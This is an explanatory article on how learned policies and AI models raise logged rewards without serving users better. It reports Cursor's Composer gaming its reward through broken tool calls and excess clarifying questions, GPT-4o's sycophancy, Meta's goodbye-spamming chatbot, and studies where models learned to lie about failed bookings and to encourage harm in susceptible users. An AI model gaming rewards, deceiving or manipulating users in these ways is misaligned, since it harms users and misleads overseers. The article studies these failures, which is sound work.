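The proof and the correction both require independent censoring, which means that among users with the same recorded context and action, the time observation ends must be independent of when the event would happen. This assumption is usually reasonable when observation ends on the date the analyst downloaded the data. It fails when users leave the log because they are dissatisfied, for example by turning off tracking in an app shortly before they would have cancelled.

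Suppose 100 subscribers get an offer. Half are satisfied, and 90% of them stay for more than 90 days. The other half are dissatisfied, and only 40% of them stay that long, so the true retention rate is 65%. The log doesn't record satisfaction. On the first day, half of the dissatisfied subscribers, and nobody else, turn off tracking. After 90 days, the log shows 45 satisfied and 10 dissatisfied subscribers still paying, which gives a naive estimate of 55%. Only 75 of the 100 subscribers were tracked, so IPCW returns 55% / 0.75 = 73%. This correction assumes that the 25 untracked subscribers were like the 75 tracked ones, but all 25 were dissatisfied, so the estimate goes from 10 points too low to about 8 points too high.

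This error can raise a policy's estimated retention. If a second offer annoys all 50 dissatisfied subscribers into turning off tracking, the log covers only the satisfied half. The corrected estimate then rises to 90% (45 / 0.5 = 90 of 100 subscribers), even if actual retention is unchanged. An automated search for the highest corrected estimate would favour offers that make unhappy users turn off tracking.

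If the log recorded satisfaction, the analyst could estimate the censoring rate for each group separately. The first offer's estimate would then be 45 / 1 + 10 / 0.5 = 65 out of 100, which is correct. The second offer would have no dissatisfied subscribers left to weight. Complaints, survey answers or a drop in use before tracking stops can stand in for satisfaction, but the analyst can't check from the log whether they capture enough of it. Without such signals, reporting a range is safer. For the first offer, the 25 missing people could all have left or all have stayed, so between 55% and 80% of subscribers lasted more than 90 days.

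Kubota and colleagues mention related work on rewards that are missing for unrecorded reasons. That work relies on a "shadow variable", roughly a recorded variable that is related to the missing reward but does not itself affect whether the reward is missing. Such variables can be hard to find. An easier improvement is to separate people who can no longer have the event from those whose records end early. A shopper who has closed their account won't buy anything through it, so the missing purchase is a real zero, and treating it as censored would inflate the conversion rate.

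### Updating a belief about a 60-day reward

Delays do more damage when a system adjusts its policy as the data come in. Such a system, called a bandit algorithm, repeatedly chooses among arms and uses their rewards to guide later choices. After a week, a bandit that counts missing conversions as zeros would shift users from policy B to policy A, and would then collect less of the data that could correct the mistake. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) adds a model of conversion and delay, much like Chapelle's, to the bandit and uses EM to correct the rewards while the experiment runs.

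A reward measured over a long period can often be predicted before the period ends. At Spotify, the reward for recommending a podcast is the number of days the user listens to it in the 60 days after discovering it. Each of those days shows whether the user came back. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) call these daily observations progressive feedback and use them to learn about newly released shows.

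Their method starts from data on older shows. Each show has a list θ of 60 averages, one for the share of listeners who are active on each day. Across shows, θ varies around a mean μ with covariance matrix Σ. Individual listeners vary around their show's averages with covariance matrix V:

$$\theta\sim N(\mu,\Sigma),\qquad Y_{\text{listener}}\sim N(\theta,V)$$

The first distribution is the prior, the system's belief about a new show before anyone has listened to it. In an earlier version of the work, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, give the update after the first ℓ days of one listener's activity, z:

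$$\mu'=\mu+\Sigma_{\cdot,\ell}\,\big(\Sigma_{\ell,\ell}+V_{\ell,\ell}\big)^{-1}\big(z_{\ell}-\mu_{\ell}\big)$$

The subscript ℓ stands for the first ℓ days and the dot for all 60. The last bracket is the difference between the observed and expected activity. The terms before it convert this difference into a change in the belief about every day, including days that haven't happened yet.

Suppose the system uses a single signal, the percentage of listeners who return the day after discovering a show. Across past shows, this return rate averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The reward averaged 6 active days, with a standard deviation of 2, and its correlation with the return rate was 0.8. If 30% of a new show's first 400 listeners return the next day, the system raises its estimate of the show's reward from 6 to 8.8 days and lowers its uncertainty from 2 days to 1.3.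 With the same return rate among only 25 listeners, the estimate would rise to 6.9 days.

Even with unlimited listeners, the uncertainty would stay at 1.2 days, because some shows with a strong second day lose their audience later, and this can be seen only in the following days. The method therefore doesn't need surrogacy, unlike an index that permanently replaces the reward with early signals. It also uses differences between shows (Σ), kept separate from differences between listeners (V), to learn what an early return predicts. Confusing the two made clickbait look good in the headline example.

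The algorithm chooses recommendations by Thompson sampling. For each user, it draws one plausible value of θ for each show from the current posterior and recommends the show with the highest resulting reward. A show with an uncertain reward sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm still recommends it to some users, but it rarely recommends a show that is almost certainly poor.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret, the reward lost compared with always recommending the best show. Apart from a small rounding term, the bound with early signals is the bound for an algorithm that waits for complete rewards, multiplied by exp(−VoPF). VoPF, the value of progressive feedback, is the information that unfinished records add about a show's average reward. In this model, the multiplier is the uncertainty with early signals divided by the uncertainty without them, which in the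 example is 1.3 / 2, or about two thirds. If early signals are useless, the multiplier is 1, and the system can learn nothing until the first rewards are complete, however many users it serves.

### A day-two proxy, waiting, and a poor prior

The researchers compared the algorithm with alternatives in a simulation based on real Spotify listeners' activity. They fitted the prior to 200 shows from late 2021 and tested the algorithms on 200 shows from early 2022. One alternative used only a return on day two as the reward. Another waited 60 days for each complete reward, and an idealised version received all 60 days of data immediately.

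The day-two algorithm lost reward at a steady rate throughout, because more data only helped it identify more reliably the shows with the best second day. The algorithm that waited did about as badly for the first 60 days, then began to improve. The algorithm that used each day's activity as it arrived lost only slightly more reward than the idealised algorithm.

In a harder version, the system always had 60 shows to choose from, and each day a new show replaced the oldest. By the time a show's first reward was complete, the show was about to be replaced. Waiting for complete rewards then did the same as the day-two proxy or slightly worse, and the algorithm with daily updates lost less than half as much as either.

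These results depend on the fitted prior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a generic one that treated the 60 days as unrelated, the algorithm did about as badly as waiting. Under that prior, a strong second day doesn't change the predictions for the third or the fortieth, so each day's activity counts only towards its own sixtieth of the reward. The method's advantage therefore comes from what it learned from older shows about how listening habits develop.

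The method could go wrong if its prior is inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues assume that the prior is correct, and acknowledge that they can't say when historical data will produce an accurate one. For example, a crime series with eight daily episodes may bring almost every listener back for a week and then end. If the older shows were mostly open-ended, the system would overrate the series until data from the later days arrived. The method can use different priors for different categories, but only if there are enough older shows of the same kind.

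### The test on Spotify's home page

Spotify tested daily updates in an A/B test with hundreds of millions of users over two months. It changed the order of podcasts on a home-page shelf called "Shows you might like", which displays only shows that are new to the user. Both versions ranked shows by the same kind of score:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{discovery}\mid\text{display})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{active days in 60}\mid\text{discovery}]$$

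The control version estimated the second factor only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave new shows a fixed default value. The treatment version updated its estimate with the unfinished records of recent listeners. The versions were otherwise identical and displayed nearly the same number of recommendations.

For recently released shows, discoveries per display were almost 30% higher in the treatment group, and active days per display were more than 50% higher. The new version moved displays from shows that listeners soon abandoned to shows they kept listening to. Across the whole shelf, active days per display rose by 7% and listening minutes by more than 10%, while discoveries per display fell slightly. An evaluation based only on discoveries would have favoured the old version. After further tests, Spotify adopted the method for podcast recommendations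 in several parts of the app.

The test measured the full 60-day outcome, so these gains don't depend on the model's own predictions. Unlike the method in the theory, both versions ranked shows by their estimated score, without the random draws of Thompson sampling, so the test supports the daily updates but not the exploration. The control waited for the full outcome, so only the simulations compare daily updates with a day-two proxy. The reported gains also count only listening that began with a click on the shelf. Some of it may have replaced listening to other shows, in which case users' total listening rose by less.

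## How can a policy raise its logged reward without serving anyone better?

Waiting for the complete reward doesn't help if a policy can raise the recorded number without improving anything. In the clickbait example, the site recorded clicks the same way for both headlines, and the error was in the assumed value of a click. A policy can also change which rewards reach the log or who produces them. For example, a coding assistant might fail in a way that the log leaves out, or a news site might drive away the readers who rarely click. Both are reward manipulation, which doesn't require intent because training and selection favour whatever raises the number.

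### Why the old log gives no warning

As the first section explained, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) assumes that the contexts and the rewards for each action stay as they were in the old log. Write d for the distribution of contexts among the recorded rows and q for the average recorded reward, with the subscript 0 for the logging policy and π for the new one. IPS estimates the first of these quantities, but the new policy will actually record the second:

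$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q_0(x,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_\pi}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q_\pi(x,a)$$

Reweighting accounts for the change in π(a | x), but not for changes in d or q. A policy changes d if it makes some kinds of row disappear or some users leave, and it changes q if it alters users' tastes or attracts fake clicks.

The old log also contains few examples of behaviour that the old policy avoided. If that policy did something once in 10,000 tasks on average, a log of 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

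### Cursor's discarded tool calls

Cursor is a coding tool now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Its AI model, Composer, reads files, edits code and runs commands for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company trains the model on users' reactions.

Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model to earn more of them, tests that nothing important got worse, and then releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from the model being trained or a nearly identical one, and there is little need for importance weights. Jackson and colleagues say that training on data from other versions would make over-optimisation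 more likely.

Cursor's Composer model works by calling tools, for example to open a file. The recording pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid the negative reward for a failed task by making an invalid call. It began to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

Suppose an assistant gets 100 tasks. It solves 90% of the 60 easy ones and 30% of the 40 hard ones, and the log records +1 for a solved task and −1 for a failure. The table compares attempting every task with producing a broken call on every hard one:

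| | Rows in the log | Mean reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every task | 100 | 0.32 | 66 |
| Broken calls, discarded | 60 | 0.80 | 54 |
| Broken calls, scored 0 | 100 | 0.48 | 54 |
| Broken calls, scored −1 | 100 | 0.08 | 54 |

When the hard tasks drop out of the log, the mean reward rises from 0.32 to 0.80, although users get 12 fewer tasks solved. An A/B test that used the same pipeline would also give a mean of 0.80.

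Off-policy evaluation (OPE) would also favour the broken calls. Suppose the old policy broke 5% of its calls on hard tasks by accident, which leaves 98 rows with a mean reward of 0.33. For the policy that breaks every call on hard tasks, the self-normalised estimate is 0.80 and the plain IPS estimate is 0.49. The weights average 0.61 instead of 1, so the check from the first section would reveal a problem. But an operator can't easily compute reliable weights when each action is a long written response.

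Cursor found a second loophole in how it rewarded edits. Part of the reward depended on the code Composer wrote, so a reply that asked a clarifying question instead of editing couldn't be penalized for bad code. Composer began deferring risky edits by asking questions.

In the third row of the table, a hard task earns −0.4 on average, so a reply that scores zero, such as a question, is better than an attempt. With this scoring, an attempt earns more than zero on average only if the chance of success is above one half. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues report that the incentive to ask never reversed, and that the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function. In the example, a fixed penalty for questions would have to exceed 0.4 to make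 hard tasks worth attempting, and it would also discourage useful questions.

Cursor also reports A/B results for Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The article gives no margins of error or test length. If Cursor counts retained edits as a share of the edits made, that share could also rise because the model avoids difficult edits. In the example, the success rate among attempted tasks likewise rises from 66% to 90% when the assistant stops attempting the hard ones. The number of tasks completed per user would be more informative.

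Discarding failures can also cause trouble in simulated training. Some developers leave out attempts that exceed the maximum length, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a team that found this made outputs lengthen too quickly. The same loophole may explain the growth, since a failing attempt that runs long enough escapes its penalty. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out long attempts in small tests and kept them in. It also had to add rewards to discourage other habits that emerged in training, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

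Keeping the failures isn't always enough. With the later Composer 2.5, Cursor found that one call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a written hint at the point of the mistake and uses the hint to correct the model's behaviour on that turn only.

### Policies that change their users

A policy can raise the average reward by changing which users stay. Suppose the news site has 50 heavy readers who click on 60% of headlines and 50 light readers who click on 20%, so 100 visits bring 40 clicks. If half the light readers leave, 75 visits bring 35 clicks. The click rate rises from 40% to 47%, but the site has fewer readers and clicks. IPS would predict neither the higher click rate nor the loss of readers and clicks, because it uses the old mix of readers.

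*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies which learning algorithms exploit changes they cause in users. An incentive to change users can exist without affecting an algorithm whose training signal leaves out the later benefit. The paper calls such an incentive hidden and uses simple games to test whether it stays hidden.

In one game, the algorithm chooses in each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1, so the reward per round is 0 if the algorithm always cooperates and −0.5 if it never does. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to change users in a way that raises reward later. The researchers wanted an algorithm trained only on the current round's reward to ignore that later gain.

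Simple one-step algorithms almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trains many copies of the algorithm and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the copies often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit when the outer loop compared them, so they were more likely to be kept.

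The Q-learning algorithm kept cooperating in three of five runs even without an outer loop. Its data on cooperation came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, so it credited the current choice with reward that the previous choice had produced.

This matters for operators who believe that one-step training makes their recommenders safe. If a company trains several one-step recommenders and keeps the one whose users are most engaged after six months, that selection is an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues suggest moving the algorithms between environments, so that each receives the benefits of another's investments. This greatly reduced cooperation in the games but did not work well in their simulated news recommender.

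In that simulation, seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came less often if they disliked what they saw. The outer loop made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so it shows which algorithms exploit them but not how strongly real readers react.

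### Why multi-step training can reward a shift

An algorithm trained to maximise reward over many steps counts later benefits directly. Suppose changing a user's taste costs c in engagement now and adds g at every later step. Over H steps, the total effect is

$$(H-1)\,g-c$$

With H = 1 this is −c, so the change does not improve a one-step algorithm's objective. If the change lasts and g is positive, it produces a net gain once H is large enough.

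*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob hates the first one, which gives a reward of -100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. The total reward from showing him the theories is therefore positive from the third step onwards. The paper proves a more general result for a model in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and can change permanently from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon brings about the change.

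A short horizon prevents this kind of influence but encourages another. Clickbait raises engagement now but lowers it later as users lose trust, so c and g are both negative. A one-step algorithm chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence users.

An earlier simulation measured how much users might lose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) gave simulated users preferences that drift towards whatever they expect to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by users' current preferences, by their initial ones, and by those they would have developed with a random feed:

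| Training | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Multi-step | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Multi-step, all three scores in the objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Multi-step training raised engagement by 31%, but users would have seen no value in the recommendations if they had kept their initial preferences. Including the other two scores in the training objective prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%.

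All three policies learned from the true simulated users, which no operator could do, so the researchers also fitted a user model to 7,500 logged histories and used it to predict the scores. Judged by users' initial preferences, the multi-step policy had a predicted score of 1.28 but a true score of −0.08. The user model still correctly ranked the multi-step policies with and without the extra scores, but it overrated the one that changed users most. A new recommender creates histories that the old log doesn't contain, and the researchers hope that logs from many different policies would reduce this problem.

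They also chose a setting in which a policy trained over multiple steps would act on its incentive to change users, and they noted that nobody had measured how often this happens in practice. The studies of advertising at Google show that real users' habits adapt to a policy over months, but they don't show that a system earns more reward because what users want has changed. Experiments with chatbots trained on user approval come closer to testing that.

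### Which changes count as manipulation?

Click logs reflect users' preferences at the time of each click, including preferences that the system created. Whether it is wrong for a system to change preferences depends on the change. A language course also changes what people enjoy reading, and that is why they take it. Krueger and colleagues want people to remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence, so they would rather remove a system's incentive to change users' preferences than reward it for keeping them fixed.

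Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose preferences should count, and found flaws in all of them. Five give the following advice about Bob, who starts out not wanting to see conspiracy theories:

| Whose preferences count | Advice | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Show them, if the horizon is long enough | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Show them, even with one step | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
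| Bob's at the start | Don't show them | Would keep him a believer if he started as one |
| Those he would have without the system | Don't show them | Gives the system no credit for helping him improve on them |
| All of his possible preferences must agree | Don't show them | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

The rewards alone don't show whether a policy's influence on someone is good for them. The same rewards could come from a pupil who hates the first piano lesson and loves the later ones, and many people would approve of the lessons' influence on that pupil.

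The 2022 paper treats a few kinds of preference change as safe and flags the rest for investigation, without making a final judgement on them. One kind it treats as safe is the change that would happen if users saw a random feed. This makes the problem measurable, but a random feed is only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender, and the method can penalise harmless changes. The operator still has to decide which changes are acceptable, and cannot get the answer by applying an estimator to the log.

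### Clicks and ratings from outsiders

Some logged rewards don't come from genuine users. A website that earns money for each ad click can run software that clicks on its ads, a seller can buy favourable reviews, and a group can coordinate its ratings to promote certain chatbot answers.

Known cases of fake rewards are large. In 2018 US prosecutors charged the alleged operators of an advertising fraud called 3ve, which used more than 1.7 million infected computers and cost businesses over $29 million. Amazon reported that it blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022. These figures cover only detected fraud, so an operator can't use them to work out how many fake rewards remain in a log.

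An advertising policy can raise its logged reward through click fraud without any contact with the people behind the fraud. Suppose users click on 1% of ads at honest websites, while software at a fraudulent site clicks on 10%. A policy that moves a tenth of its ads to the fraudulent site raises the overall click rate from 1% to 1.9%, but the extra clicks are worthless and genuine clicks fall by a tenth. If the old log includes both kinds of site, IPS will predict the higher click rate correctly, and an A/B test will confirm it.

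Outsiders can also change which policy wins a comparison. On the news site, users click on 50% of clickbait headlines and 40% of plain ones. Suppose someone sends automated visitors that click on every plain headline and no clickbait. If they make up more than one visit in eleven, the plain headlines get the higher click rate. The propensities are still correct and the weights still average about 1, so the usual checks don't detect the fake visits. When two policies are nearly equal, far fewer fake visits are enough to change the winner.

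Ratings are easier to distort because few users give them. If users rate 1% of 100,000 conversations, 300 planted ratings make up 23% of all ratings. Jackson and colleagues say their noisy reward requires large batches of data. Large batches average out random errors, but not planted ratings that all push in the same direction.

### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward manipulation is a bigger risk when a model trains on live users, because every step from data collection to reward calculation may contain a loophole. But they argue that a model is also less likely to get away with it. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get work done and will notice the cheating. Each attempt then "becomes a bug report" that helps the company improve its training.

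Some evidence supports this view. In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward there. Cursor also found and fixed both loopholes in its live training.

However, neither case shows that users' reactions are enough. A broken tool call presumably annoyed the person waiting for the result, but the pipeline discarded those examples. Cursor noticed the excess clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, but the reward itself favoured them. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, which it did not do in either case.

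Users are also unlikely to report some kinds of manipulation. Bob doesn't complain about conspiracy theories once he believes them, readers who have left the site no longer give feedback, and automated visitors never submit complaints.

Delayed harm is a harder test of the argument, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares how code quality changed over months in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor and 1,380 similar projects that hadn't.

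In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases persisted. Much of the rise came from the projects having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects of similar size and activity. Greater complexity and more warnings also slowed later development.

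Developers who accepted the code in the first hour could not have reported these problems. Cursor measures success partly by whether an edit stays in the codebase, but code that makes a project harder to maintain can stay there for years. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release 288 versions in 60 days, so the damage would be hard to trace to the version that caused it.

The study doesn't show that training on users' reactions caused the damage. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before Cursor trained Composer this way, and developers could choose models from several companies. Projects also weren't assigned to use Cursor at random, so adopters may have differed from other projects in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers think the speed gain faded partly because some developers stopped using Cursor.

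Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. This should make it easier to catch a model that avoids the difficult part of a task. But it would not reveal a maintenance problem that takes two months to appear, unless the company follows the code for that long.

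## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval?

Cursor rewards its coding model according to what programmers do with its edits. Many chatbot answers have no such result to record, so some developers use a more direct signal: whether users say they like the answer. People often like agreement, so a model trained on their approval may become sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them when it should correct them.

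### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

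The company tests many such adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. Adding either new signal alone at a quarter of the weight leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Adding both at a quarter each puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which neither separate test would have revealed.

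Offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, but none of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over these impressions and launched the model.

The A/B test couldn't establish whether the new model served users better, because one of its main measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the company had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well on that measure either way.

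The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Based on what it had seen by Sunday, the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add sycophancy to its standard evaluations.

OpenAI's explanation, which it calls an early assessment, doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The company made several changes at once and published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward. It says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift. Lambert (2025) goes further in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggesting that the model over-optimised a reward that was too easy to satisfy. This is plausible,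 but Lambert is an outsider who inferred it from the same explanation.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published an experiment that isolates the effect of a reward based on user approval. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart emoji to an answer, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward.

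Meta first checked the predictor on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The predictor's average score for each version's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions that the version produced in live tests. Comparing versions rather than users is the right test for choosing a version. But the result only shows that the predictor can predict heart reactions, and Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn them.

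Next, the researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
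| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, including to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes are an obvious case of reward manipulation, but they explain little of the gain. If they kept receiving hearts at twice the average rate, their larger share would raise the total by only about 2%, compared with the actual increase of 28%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may have valued that tone for its own sake. However, the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes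 penalised justified refusals, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate answer.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict retention. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The largest gain in that share during the experiment was only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise those odds by about 0.02% even if hearts caused people to stay. The relationship comes from comparing users, so it may not hold between versions of the chatbot.

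The smaller gain is also statistically uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same person may have sent many of them. The researchers considered a weight of 0.1 a good compromise and suggested that a future system could reward hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness.

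### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Meta's test shows what happened on average, but a chatbot can also treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users because such a chatbot could harm real people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on conversations rated by other language models playing the users. The training method uses single answers marked good or bad, the same form as thumbs ratings.

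| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking failed | To say that it had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky act | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

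The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The conversations had only one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent it.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users reward harmful answers. When these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. This policy earns the most approval, because the other 98% would have rated the harmful answers badly. The susceptible users' profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held with other cues.

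Misbehavior toward a small group of users is easy to miss in an average. If the model misbehaves only with 2% of users, the overall rate of harmful answers rises by at most two percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which contain no such users, the model scored the same as before training.

The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data, even until they made up three quarters of it, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

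The study shows that a chatbot trained on user approval can learn to find and exploit susceptible users if their feedback rewards harm. The researchers wrote that feedback into the simulation, so the study can't show how many real users give it. Williams and colleagues call the setting with risky acts unrealistic, but it is the closest to the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, since the chatbot gets better ratings later by first changing what the user does.

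### Ratings before and after the consequences

The user in the booking example approves because they don't yet know that they have no ticket. A rating collected at the airport would be very different. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare the two kinds of rating. Let s be the true state of the world, z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U the value of what the user then does. An immediate rating and a later one measure roughly

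$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

where b is what the user believes about the world and P is how the world is likely to be. The chatbot's answer can raise the first quantity by making the user too optimistic. It can raise the second only by leading the user to a better decision.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, so the researchers simulated them. They trained two shopping assistants on ratings from a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer rated one assistant straight after the conversation, and rated the other only after learning whether the product met their needs. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them had it, while the other assistant told the truth.

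The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement to meet, talked to one assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. The measure of true utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

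| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Later rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, so an A/B test based only on those ratings would have given no reason to prefer the honest one. But the other assistant left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

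The shopping task suited later ratings because a single fact settled whether the purchase was a mistake. The consequences of advice about a career or a marriage take years to appear, and a simulation of them may be wrong. Later ratings also don't help when the chatbot has changed what the user wants, as with Bob, who would still approve of the conspiracy theories a year later.

### What flattering answers do to people

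Several experiments have measured how people react to flattering answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most outside readers had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

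Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. In the live conversations, flattery also made people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Training a system on these ratings would therefore favour answers that made people less willing to make amends.

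These figures compare flattery with disapproval, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Some participants in the live study may also have been right about their conflict, in which case feeling less need to apologise is not a harm.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks of conversations about personal matters. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The sycophantic group also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice, though they spent as much time with other people as before. The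 effects are small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to call it the most objective, a difference that a thumbs-up doesn't record.

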